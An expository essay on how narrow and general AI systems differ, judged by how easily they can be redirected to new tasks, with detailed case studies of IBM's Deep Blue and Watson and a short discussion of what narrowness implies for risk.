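# Narrow and General AI Systems: Redirection to New Tasks and What It Means for Risk

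## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and the test of redirection

In artificial intelligence (AI), a narrow system works in a single domain, such as chess or driving, while a general system works in many. A domain is a field of tasks that share inputs, actions and a standard of success. The terms usually also imply that engineers would have to rebuild a narrow system before it could do a different kind of work, while a general system could do the new work with little or no change. People disagree about whether this is the right way to distinguish the two, and about whether the distinction has anything to do with danger. Much AI policy depends on the distinction. For example, some writers on AI safety want developers to build only narrow systems, and the European Union's AI Act attaches duties to models above a certain breadth.

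Both terms are fairly recent. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of inventor Ray Kurzweil's books. Goertzel (2007) illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and with the driverless car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge for a Stanford team. The contrasting term, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), goes back to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud and spread after Goertzel put it on the cover of a 2005 collection of papers. AGI still has no agreed definition. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) does not think this is a great obstacle, since biologists can study viruses without a crisp definition of life.

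### Yampolskiy's criterion

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that society could get most of the benefits of AI from "domain expert" systems without ever building AGI. In 2013 a commenter on the online forum LessWrong asked him how AGI-like a system could be and still count as a domain expert. The commenter added that loose terms work well enough in conversation but badly in policy.

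Yampolskiy answered that a system is domain-specific if nobody can switch it to a different domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue cannot sort mail, and Watson, the IBM question-answering machine that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, cannot drive a car. He had no AGI to offer as a contrast, so he used people. An employer can put an average person to work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter without redesigning the person. His 2015 book repeats the passage almost word for word.

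Yampolskiy allowed that a new cook may need some teaching, and added that people learn efficiently, sometimes only by watching. Deep Blue could not learn to sort mail from demonstrations. The criterion therefore permits teaching but not redesign, and the teaching must be quick, though he did not specify how quick. Most of the problems with the criterion arise because teaching and redesign are much harder to tell apart in software than in people.

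Yampolskiy later took back part of the human example. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) defines a general agent as one that can learn anything any other agent can learn, and denies that human beings qualify. One of his arguments comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut the nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres in a random but fixed order. No information would be lost, because every point of the image would still reach the brain, though in the wrong place. Yet LeCun is confident that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even if the surgeon operated in infancy, because its wiring depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points. On this account, human vision is specialised and happens to suit the world people live in.

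In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) also doubt that humans are truly general, and argue that researchers should aim for specialised systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important. When LeCun dismissed general intelligence as "complete BS" in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly contradicted him, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. The 2013 criterion doesn't depend on humans being fully general, because it requires only a person who can change jobs without redesign. But the dispute does show that generality comes in degrees, and that the human worker is a convenient reference point on the scale rather than its upper limit.

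### Goertzel's criterion and Chollet's scale

Goertzel reports an older way to tell narrow systems from general ones. If a narrow system's context or specified behavior changes even a little, a human generally has to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works as well as it did. This test uses a small change, while Yampolskiy's uses a large one, from chess to the post office. The two tests do not always agree, and a scale from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, helps to show where they differ.

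Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every possible game shows no generalization, because it never meets a new situation. Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a known task, as when an image classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs labels photographs it has not seen. Broad generalization is the ability to handle a whole field of activity without further human help, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside biology. He reserves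 "generality" for the human version of extreme generalization and distinguishes it from "universality", competence at any task the universe might present, which he does not consider a reasonable goal.

A car that can drive itself anywhere would not need to be redesigned for a new city, weather or traffic law, so it hardly seems narrow by Goertzel's criterion. It still cannot sort mail, so it is narrow by Yampolskiy's. The two criteria also disagree about the language models of 2023, but in the opposite direction. A user could ask ChatGPT for a recipe and then for help with a contract without anyone redesigning it, yet Goertzel classed such models as narrow. He conceded that their scope was broader than that of any single human mind, but he held that it was closed, because it covered tasks exemplified on the Internet at the time of training and the models could not carry what they had learned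 into really different contexts. He proposed calling such systems "closed-scope" rather than "narrow".

The second disagreement reflects an old question about whether a general system is one that has many skills or one that can acquire new ones. The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence* firmly favors acquisition and treats a large stock of knowledge as irrelevant. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likewise defines narrow AI partly by its training for a specific task or family of tasks and partly by its inability to transfer what it has learned. Yampolskiy's criterion is more permissive, since a machine that already had a thousand skills could meet it by switching among them without learning anything.

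### Four ways to put a system to new work

Redirecting a system means putting it to work in a new domain. People can do this in several ways, some of which take more human effort than others.

The easiest way to redirect a system is to instruct it. Someone describes the new task, perhaps with a few examples, and the system does it without any internal change. Fine-tuning takes more work. Developers collect a smaller set of data from the new task and train the existing model further on it, which changes the model's numerical parameters, or weights, but not its code. They can also retrain from scratch, discarding the old weights and running the same learning program on new data, so only the learning program carries over to the new domain. Redesign takes the most work, because engineers change the code, the way the system represents its inputs, or the hardware. These options are ordered by human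 effort rather than money, since retraining a large model can use far more computing than rewriting a small program.

Whether Chollet's cat-and-dog classifier can be redirected depends on which methods are allowed. Suppose a clinic wants to use it to sort X-rays of wrists into broken and intact. Nobody can instruct the classifier to do this, because it accepts only a picture and returns one of two labels. A developer with labelled X-rays could fine-tune it until the output that used to mean "cat" meant "broken", without changing the code that defines the network. Retraining from scratch might also work, but it would probably require more X-rays, since the network would lose whatever it had learned about edges and shapes. If the clinic wanted the system to transcribe dictated notes instead, somebody would have to redesign it to accept sound and produce sentences.

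The classifier is narrow if anything beyond an instruction counts as redesign. But if fine-tuning counts as teaching, the classifier has moved from pets to medicine without redesign, and is not narrow with respect to that move. Yampolskiy allowed his human worker lessons, so the test should allow them for the machine too, and fine-tuning is the obvious equivalent. A defender of the criterion could reply that a person needs to see only a few X-rays, and that the criterion includes the word "efficiently" to account for this difference. That is a good reply, but it makes narrowness a matter of degree, when the test was supposed to give a yes-or-no answer.

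A claim that an AI system "cannot switch domains" can be checked only if it specifies how much time, data and money the system may use to switch. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, made a similar suggestion in 2016 for forecasts of human-level AI, which it said should state how much training the machine may have. A forecaster interested in jobs might ask when machines could replace median workers in 70% of occupations after twelve months of training at human cost. A forecaster interested in loss of control might ask when machines could match a 90th-percentile worker in occupations such as computer security and negotiation after one month of training at any cost.

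### Domain, system and goal

Even with an allowance for training, the criterion leaves open what a domain is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) described an AGI as a machine that could cope with a very wide range of situations in the way that Deep Blue copes with any chess position. Deep Blue looks narrow because people group the enormous variety of positions it handles under "chess". Someone who counted openings and endgames as separate domains would have to call it slightly general. Similarly, anyone who takes the domain to be image classification will object that the network in the X-ray example never left it.

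Yampolskiy (2016), in a list of AI milestones, describes Watson as "capable of mastering any domain of knowledge", though three years earlier he had used it as an example of a machine that could not change domains. The two statements are compatible if law and medicine are domains of knowledge and driving is a different sort of domain, but then a machine could master every subject in a library and still be narrow.

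It is equally unclear what should count as the system. It could be the trained model with its current weights, or the learning method that produced the model. If it is the learning method, retraining from scratch is a normal use of the system rather than a replacement of it. Chollet distinguishes between handling situations that the system has not met and handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. He points out that these are the same if one treats the developer as part of the system. His cautionary example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. The programmer had worked out the abstract solution and written it into the code, so the intelligence on display was largely the programmer's. Likewise, when engineers move a learning method from one domain to another, some of the adaptability is theirs.

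The system might also be larger than the model. Most deployed models run inside a harness, the software that feeds them inputs, keeps their memory and carries out their actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the same model can have a very different profile depending on the tools and environment that developers give it. Goertzel counts a language model and a calculating program together as one language-model system as long as the model coordinates the work, but not once the model is merely one component among many. The boundary matters because engineers can build a broad system from narrow parts. Yampolskiy suggests that an agent that combined the translation, game-playing and art-generating programs of 2020 would on average outperform any individual person across all possible domains. That claim is contestable, but the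 combined agent could at least switch among its own domains without redesign, which none of its parts could do.

Redirecting a system, which means changing its domain, can also be confused with retargeting it, which means changing the goal it pursues. A system can be retargeted within the same domain. For example, a programmer could make a chess program play to lose by reversing the sign of the score it maximises. The board, the rules and the search would stay the same, so the program would be exactly as narrow as before. Yampolskiy's criterion concerns only domains and does not cover how hard it is to change a system's goal within one.

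A system that is easy to redirect to new tasks is not always easy to retarget to a new goal. People are the most adaptable workers available and can change jobs with a little teaching. They are also reasonably good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map. But in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet notes that they perform far worse when asked for the longest route through the same points, and do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point next.

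### Skill and autonomy

The words "narrow" and "general" don't describe how powerful a system is. Deep Blue was better at chess than any human, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts both it and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, as superhuman at a single task. Chollet explains why people easily confuse skill with generality. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and observers are right to infer that ability. The inference fails for machines because their makers can produce skill at one task with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

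*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures performance and generality separately. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill. It ranges from "emerging" (roughly the level of an unskilled person) through "competent" (the median skilled adult) to superhuman. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level. The paper classes Watson as competent and narrow. As of September 2023, it classes ChatGPT as general but only emerging, because ChatGPT wrote short essays competently but did most other things worse. The paper's general category includes the ability to learn new skills, in line with the view that existing skills alone are not enough.

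Autonomy is the capacity to act without step-by-step direction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that "Levels of AGI" grades autonomy as a feature of how people and a system work together and does not require it for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also separate autonomy from generality, and they add two more scales. Efficacy measures how much a system can affect its environment and how consequential that environment is, and goal complexity measures the complexity of the goals it can handle. They rate agents from 0 to 5 on all four scales, where agents are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction in between. They also rate some systems that only partly fit that description.

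| System, as rated by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is narrower than either language model in the table but scores higher on autonomy and efficacy. AlphaGo, the narrowest of the four, plays a game with less human involvement than ChatGPT-3.5 needed in a conversation. These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they describe models that are now old, but they are enough to show that a narrower system can score higher on autonomy and efficacy than a more general one.

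Two categories may be too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, contrasts the narrow and general columns of "Levels of AGI" with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five grades of generality, which run from a single task, through a family of related tasks such as board games, to all human cognitive work. Where a system sits on this finer scale is still partly a matter of opinion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests do not yet cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

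### Narrowness and safety

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give some reason to think that knowing a system is narrow helps in judging whether it is safe. They write that a highly specialised agent may cause serious trouble in its own field but is unlikely to produce systemic effects across many sectors, whereas a general agent may carry risks from one sector to another or behave unexpectedly in settings its makers never considered. A narrow system is also easier to test if its makers can predict the situations it will face.

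Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, connect the level of risk most directly with efficacy, and they rate their driverless car higher on efficacy than their language models. Yampolskiy says more bluntly that an AI does not have to be general to be dangerous, and that superiority to humans in "a few strategic domains" would suffice. This may be consistent with his earlier preference for domain experts, since narrow systems could be less dangerous than general ones on the whole even if some of them are very dangerous.

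Calling a system "narrow" may mean that, as it stands, it can do nothing outside its domain, which leaves open how much harm it can do inside. The label may instead mean that nobody could easily put the system to other work. To check that, an inspector would need to know which of the four ways of redirecting the system are open, to whom, and what resources each would take. Neither meaning rules out that someone will give the system a different goal within its domain.

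## Deep Blue, a machine that could only play chess

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and the sixth, and the other three were draws. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine at IBM, described it in the paper *Deep Blue* (2002). It combined a computer that IBM sold to ordinary customers with hardware that IBM had made only for chess. Whether anyone could have used Deep Blue for other work depends on which part is meant.

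### How the machine chose a move

The basic method goes back to Claude Shannon. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) showed that a machine could not play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and a typical game lasts about 40 moves on each side, so there are roughly 10^120 possible games. A machine that checked a million of them per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

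Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is for White. His illustrative formula counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and then subtracted Black's total, calculated the same way. The machine chooses its move by assuming that each side will play what is best for itself, a procedure called minimax. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best replies, the three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6 to White, so White plays the first. Deep Blue used a faster version of minimax, alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice, and it looked further ahead along forcing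 lines such as a series of checks.

The host computer was an IBM RS/6000 SP with 30 processors, each connected to 16 chess chips, 480 in all. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the others. They searched a little further and passed the new positions to the chips, which searched the last few moves and scored the results. The designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, gave an average speed of 200 million positions per second. The 2002 paper gave an average of 126 million for the longer searches of the match.

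The chips supplied most of this speed. IBM took three years to design the version that played Kasparov in 1996, then made a major revision for the 1997 rematch (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). Each chip had circuits for generating legal chess moves, controlling the search and evaluating positions. According to the Hot Chips slides, the team aimed to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the chip, along with terms to correct the known weaknesses of chess computers. The finished evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file, and the team chose most of the features and their weights by hand.

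Deep Blue also had stored knowledge. Grandmasters, mainly Joel Benjamin, prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions with recommended moves, and the team added statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games for positions outside the book. For the endgame, Deep Blue had tables with the correct result of every position with five or fewer pieces on the board.

### Which parts could do other work

The host computer was easy to redirect. IndustryWeek pointed out that IBM had not developed the RS/6000 SP to beat Kasparov, and that similar systems were used for hundreds of scientific and commercial tasks at more than 2,800 sites. But one of these machines running weather-forecasting software had nothing in common with Deep Blue except the model of computer.

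Tree search could also be used on other problems of the right form. Checkers is the easiest case, since two players take turns and both can see the whole board. Engineers who wanted Deep Blue to play checkers could have kept the minimax rule and the scheme for dividing a search among many processors. They would have needed new move-generation software, a new evaluation function, a new opening book, and new endgame tables. The chips would have been useless because their circuits produced only chess moves, and without them the machine would have lost most of its speed.

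Shannon had foreseen the trade-off. He thought the ideal chess computer would replace the arithmetic unit with a "chess organ" built for chess calculations. This would be much faster but cost too much, so he designed his chess program for a general-purpose computer instead. IBM could afford the specialized hardware, which made Deep Blue faster but couldn't be used for anything except chess.

The team could adjust how the chips played chess by changing the feature weights in software, and it had left a connection for reprogrammable hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. With different weights, Deep Blue could have played more cautiously or played to lose. In the terms used earlier, Deep Blue was easy to retarget but very hard to redirect.

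Adapting Deep Blue to sort mail would have taken even more work than adapting it to play checkers. Mail sorting has no opponent and no alternating moves, so minimax has no use there. Engineers would have had to add a scanner, software to read handwriting, and machinery to move the envelopes. Deep Blue relied on an IBM engineer even to move its chess pieces.

Deep Blue could not be redirected to checkers without a redesign, even though checkers is played on the same board. Nobody could instruct it to play checkers, because it accepted only chess positions. It also had no trained network to fine-tune and no general learning program to run again on checkers games. It was therefore clearly narrow by Yampolskiy's criterion.

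IBM nevertheless says that the project influenced its later products. Its history page, *Deep Blue*, describes uses of the machine's architecture in financial modelling, where firms must quickly estimate the value and risk of many portfolios, and of related advances in data mining and drug development. Dataquest's *Algorithms and parallel processing Daring To Think Deep* describes an IBM programme called Deep Computing, which combined the parallel machines and algorithms of scientific computing with the large databases of business. IBM was selling these computers, so it had a reason to emphasise the connection. Even by IBM's account, later work drew on the parallel hardware and the experience of using it on very large problems, not on the circuits that generated chess moves, which have no use in portfolio analysis.

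### Why people expected more from chess

Shannon admitted that a chess program might have no practical importance. He hoped it would be a "wedge" into harder problems, such as building machines to translate languages, route telephone calls, design circuits and carry out logical deductions. Chess was a good place to start because it had exact rules and an exact goal, was neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and suited digital computers. People also generally believed that playing it well required thinking, so a good chess machine would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

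In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) had even higher hopes, and suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. This was reasonable at the time. No machine could examine every line of play, so a strong program would apparently need some human-like judgement about which moves to consider, and that judgement might be useful for other tasks. Their program chose moves by considering goals such as king safety and control of the centre.

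Deep Blue needed much less of this judgement. It examined far more positions than any person could, and experts had already specified what it should look for in them. Five years before the match, Barney Pell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, had described the problem in *METAGAME* (Pell, 1992). He asked readers to imagine a researcher who will soon receive the rules of an unfamiliar game, will have a fixed time to write a program that plays it, and will earn money for every game the program wins. He then asked what advice specialists in computer games could offer.

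They could recommend the best existing program for each game, such as Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, for chess, but a chess program would be useless for any other game. They could recommend fast tree search, which is more general, but tree search needs an evaluation function, and the researcher would have to find out which features of the new game matter. Machine learning did not yet solve this problem. Most learning programs of the time learned by watching or playing strong opponents, and Pell gives an example of what a program would miss without such opponents. A passed pawn is one that no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far side of the board, where it can become a queen. Getting it there takes many careful moves, so two beginner programs playing each other will rarely see it happen and won't learn that passed pawns are valuable.

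Pell concluded that when a program plays one game well, it often means the researcher has analysed the game well. His remedy was a tournament in which programs receive the rules of newly generated games after their programmers can no longer help. He suggested giving the programs 24 hours to study each game before playing it.

Pell then built a program for such a contest. *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) describes METAGAMER, which could play any game in a class that included chess, checkers, Chinese chess and shogi. It took the rules as input, worked out how to represent the game and how much each piece was worth, and built an evaluation function for a generic search engine. It did not learn from experience, yet its piece values resembled those of experts, and it was competitive the first time it played each game. METAGAMER could switch from chess to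 checkers because it did the analysis that Deep Blue's team did by hand. It still relied on general knowledge about chess-like games that Pell had supplied. Much later, AlphaZero learned its evaluations by playing against itself.

Pell's argument applies to the analysis of the game as a whole, not to the choice of individual moves. Deep Blue's designers knew what generally makes a position good, and the machine used that knowledge to find moves in particular positions that they were not strong enough players to find themselves. Deep Blue was therefore better at chess than its designers, which raises the question of how they could be sure what it would do.

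### Predicting the goal without predicting the moves

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses how engineers make machines safe. They usually do this by imagining what could happen to the machine. The designers of a nuclear reactor, for example, consider failing valves and rising temperatures, and design the reactor so that neither causes a catastrophe. A toaster's designer plans for bread but not for cloth, so cloth put in the toaster may catch fire.

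The builders of Deep Blue could not choose its moves in advance. There are too many chess positions to list, and if the programmers had entered the move they thought best in each one, the machine would have played no better than they did. They had to give up predicting individual moves, but they had good reason to believe that the moves would tend to lead to a win under the rules of chess.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a general system would pose a different kind of problem, because it would act in situations that neither its designers nor its users had imagined. A short list of permitted actions could not cover these situations, just as it could not cover everything people do to get food. The designers would have to define good behavior by its consequences, for example by requiring that they not harm people. A system can meet such a requirement only if it can predict the consequences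 of its actions, which a toaster, for example, cannot do. They compare the designer to an engineer who has no idea whether his airplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises that it is very safe. Since nobody could check the system's behavior in every setting, inspectors would have to check what it was trying to do.

On this argument, Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal and knew it would pursue that goal only on a chessboard. The makers of a general system might know its goal but would not know where or how the system would pursue it. This difference is real, but Deep Blue was confined to chess partly by its narrowness, since its search covered only chess positions, and partly because its only output was a chess move, which a person then carried out.

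If IBM had kept the chess program and replaced the human operator with a robot arm, the program would have been just as narrow, but the arm could have crushed a player's fingers. This would have been an accident, since the program's search doesn't represent fingers, and engineers know how to guard against such accidents. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that a robot arm that avoids crushing people poses no new ethical challenge.

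Suppose instead that IBM had kept the operator but replaced the chess program with a general system that could reason about Kasparov, the audience and IBM's share price. The system could still only name moves. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves per game. Choosing one of 30 moves conveys about five bits of information, so a whole game conveys at most about 200 bits, or roughly 25 typed characters, and that assumes the system doesn't try to win. It might unsettle its opponent, but it would have little other influence on the world.

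The comparison suggests that Deep Blue was harmless mainly because its output was restricted. Its narrowness gave a different protection, since the machine could not make plans involving anything outside the game. That protection would have remained even if someone had connected the machine to other equipment, which is much easier than redesigning a chip.

An incident in the match illustrates the value of restricting a system's output. In the first game, Deep Blue made a sacrifice so strange that Kasparov suspected human interference. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* reports that Campbell explained the move years later: the program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard made it play one at random. The programmers' confidence that the machine would play to win was mistaken for that move, but the worst possible result was a lost game because Deep Blue could only play chess.

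A bad decision would do more harm in other domains than in chess. Shannon's list of possible machines included one for making strategic decisions in simplified military operations. If an army acted on its decisions, such a machine could do great damage without leaving its domain. Its programmers would also lack an exact definition of winning, which the rules of chess gave Deep Blue's programmers.

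A small output does not guarantee safety either. Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin their chapter with an imaginary bank that uses a machine-learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The program is not given applicants' race, yet it rejects black applicants who appear as qualified as white applicants it accepts. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the program is a complicated neural network, but an auditor who can inspect a simpler program may discover that it relies on whether applicants previously lived in poor neighborhoods. The program works in a single domain and produces only a recommendation, which conveys less information than a chess move, but the bank uses that recommendation to decide who can buy a house.

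## Watson, a question-answering machine moved to medicine

The first programs that answered questions in ordinary English were almost as narrow as Deep Blue, even though question answering seems a much broader task than chess. In *Baseball*, Green, Wolf and colleagues (1961) described a program they had written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to answer questions about a single season of American League baseball. The program's data covered only the date, place, teams and score of each game.

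The program turned each question into a short list of things to match. For "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" the list gave the team as the Red Sox, the month as July, the day as 7 and the place as unknown. The program then searched for a game that matched the first three entries and printed the place. It could not handle words such as "and", "or", "most" and "highest". It could still answer millions of different questions, but that did not make it broad, just as the enormous number of possible chess positions does not make a chess program broad.

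Green and colleagues expected most of the program to work on other records, such as votes. The grammar routines used only parts of speech, and the search routines would accept any data arranged in a hierarchy. However, the dictionary defined some words with small pieces of code, some of it specific to baseball, so each new subject would probably need new code.

A decade later, the computer scientist William Woods and his colleagues built LUNAR, which answered geologists' questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database listed aluminum as "AL203". *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) reports that LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly at a 1971 demonstration. It failed on 12% because of clerical errors, such as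 dictionary mistakes, and on 10% because of serious problems in interpreting the question. According to Vice, the geologists asked 111 questions, and the system did much worse with non-geologists.

Woods developed his method for airline schedules. To check whether it would work on other databases, he looked for one that nobody had designed for question answering, and adapted the system to answer questions about the grammar his own program used to analyse English sentences. His method could therefore be redirected to a new subject, even though each finished system covered only one. But it needed a database in which someone had already organised the facts, whereas IBM's Watson found most of its answers in ordinary text.

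### How Watson answered a clue

IBM wanted a public challenge to follow Deep Blue, preferably one with more obvious business uses. It chose *Jeopardy!*, in which three contestants respond to clues on almost any subject. A correct response adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so contestants need to judge how likely they are to be right before they press the buzzer. They have about three seconds to decide.

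*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains why a larger version of LUNAR's database would not have been enough. A sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half the clues. Watson could answer fewer than 2% of clues just by looking up the answer in a database. For the rest it relied largely on encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, which IBM had stored in advance because the rules of the challenge did not allow Watson to search the web.

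One example is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson first analysed the clue, using several grammatical methods to work out how the words were related, and looked for the part that the answer should replace. Here that part is "He", so the answer should be a man, and replacing "He" with his name should produce a true statement.

Watson next ran several kinds of search on its sources and extracted names and titles from the results, typically producing several hundred candidate answers. The engineers cared more about including the right answer than about excluding wrong ones, because Watson could only choose from these candidates. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. A quick filter then reduced the list to about 100 candidates for closer examination.

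For each remaining candidate, Watson searched for more evidence, often by repeating the search with the candidate's name added. One passage it found for this clue was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then rated how well the evidence supported each candidate. One counted the important words that the clue and the passage had in common, and another looked for similar sequences of words. Ford and Nixon scored about equally on these, because both names appear in the passage. A third program compared grammatical structure. The clue describes the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that is Nixon, so Nixon scored higher.

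Other scoring programs used facts about places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A program that checked dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

Watson then merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores. To decide how much each score should count, the engineers had run Watson on questions with known answers and used machine learning to find the weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The weights varied with the type of question, since evidence that helps with a factual clue may be useless for a pun. Watson used the combined scores to rank the candidates and estimate the probability that the first one was correct.

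Watson used this confidence estimate to decide whether to press the buzzer. Suppose a system can answer 40 of 100 clues correctly. If it answers all of them, it is right 40% of the time. If it can tell perfectly which of its answers are right and attempts only the 50 clues it is most confident about, it gets 40 of those 50 right, or 80%. Better confidence estimates can therefore make a contestant much stronger without adding to its knowledge.

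All this took two hours per clue on a single processor. IBM divided the work among 2,500 processor cores and reduced the time to between three and five seconds.

### What Watson achieved on Jeopardy!

By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of clues and answer about 85% of those correctly. Ferrucci and colleagues compared this with nearly 2,000 past games, whose winners had usually answered 40% to 50% of the clues, 85% to 95% of them correctly. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, had answered 62% of the clues on average, 92% of them correctly. The comparison somewhat favors Watson, because the human winners could answer only when they beat two opponents to the buzzer.

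Watson played Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown in January 2011. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that Watson "soundly defeated" both after his team had worked on it for almost four years. The match aired a month later, and Watson won the $1 million first prize. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that a few games would not be a statistically meaningful test of how well Watson answered questions, because luck and betting affect the result. Their tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are better evidence of its ability.

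IBM and the show's producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures, sound or video, which Watson could not process, and clues that needed a spoken explanation from the host. In one category of the second kind, the host tells contestants that each clue is a word made from two postal abbreviations and that they must name the states. The answer to the clue "Vain" is therefore Virginia and Indiana. A human contestant can start playing this new game after hearing a single sentence, but Watson could not, so it could not be redirected by instruction even within the quiz show.

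### Moving the method to other questions

IBM had already learned that a question-answering system may not transfer well to another set of questions. Before Watson, four IBM researchers had spent six years building PIQUANT, a system mainly for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search and question-answering programs. TREC's questions were much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues, and systems had a week to answer 500 of them. PIQUANT got about a third of them right and ranked among the best systems. After four weeks of adaptation, it answered only 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly. OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, also scored below 15%, though IBM had made little effort to adapt it.

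IBM then stopped trying to extend PIQUANT and built a new architecture, DeepQA, on which Watson ran. Engineers could add a search method or scoring program to DeepQA without rewriting the others, and the learned weights determined how much influence the addition had. In 2008 IBM and Carnegie Mellon tested whether this design made it easier to move the system from *Jeopardy!* to TREC.

Without any changes, DeepQA answered about 35% of the TREC questions correctly. The researchers spent only a few weeks finding and adding components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that recognised the types of answer TREC required. They also trained the ranking program on TREC questions, and accuracy rose to more than 60%. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, the unadapted system scored 51% and the adapted one 67%, nearly as high as its score on *Jeopardy!* clues.

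These results show transfer between tasks, but also a continuing need for engineers. The unadapted system improved by 16 points in two years, while the team was mostly working on *Jeopardy!*, so some of that work evidently helped with other questions. Adaptation still added 16 points in 2010. It involved both training, which Yampolskiy's criterion permits, and new code, which it does not. The adaptation was also relatively easy, because both sets of questions mostly asked for facts and the researchers could take components from two systems they already had for TREC.

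### Watson in medicine

Medicine was an attractive next step because doctors have more published evidence than they can read. Researchers had been building medical AI programs since at least the 1970s, when one of them produced Internist-1. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* describes Neil Mehta, a Cleveland Clinic physician who watched Watson's victory and wondered what it might do for his profession.

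IBM gave an early demonstration in 2011. As the presenters added symptoms and facts about a patient, Watson's leading diagnosis changed from uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, to Behcet's disease and finally to Lyme disease, with 73% confidence. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) notes that the medical version listed all possible answers with their probabilities, while the quiz version gave only one. This change was sensible and easy, since Watson already ranked many candidates.

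Finding good candidate answers was harder. In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) described how to adapt the system to health care. It needed medical texts to search, medical questions with known answers for training, and components that could handle medical language. General encyclopedias and news articles would not contain enough detail, and weights learned from quiz clues might give some kinds of evidence too much or too little importance. For example, how often a name appears in the news may help identify a film star but is little help in determining whether a patient has a rare disease.

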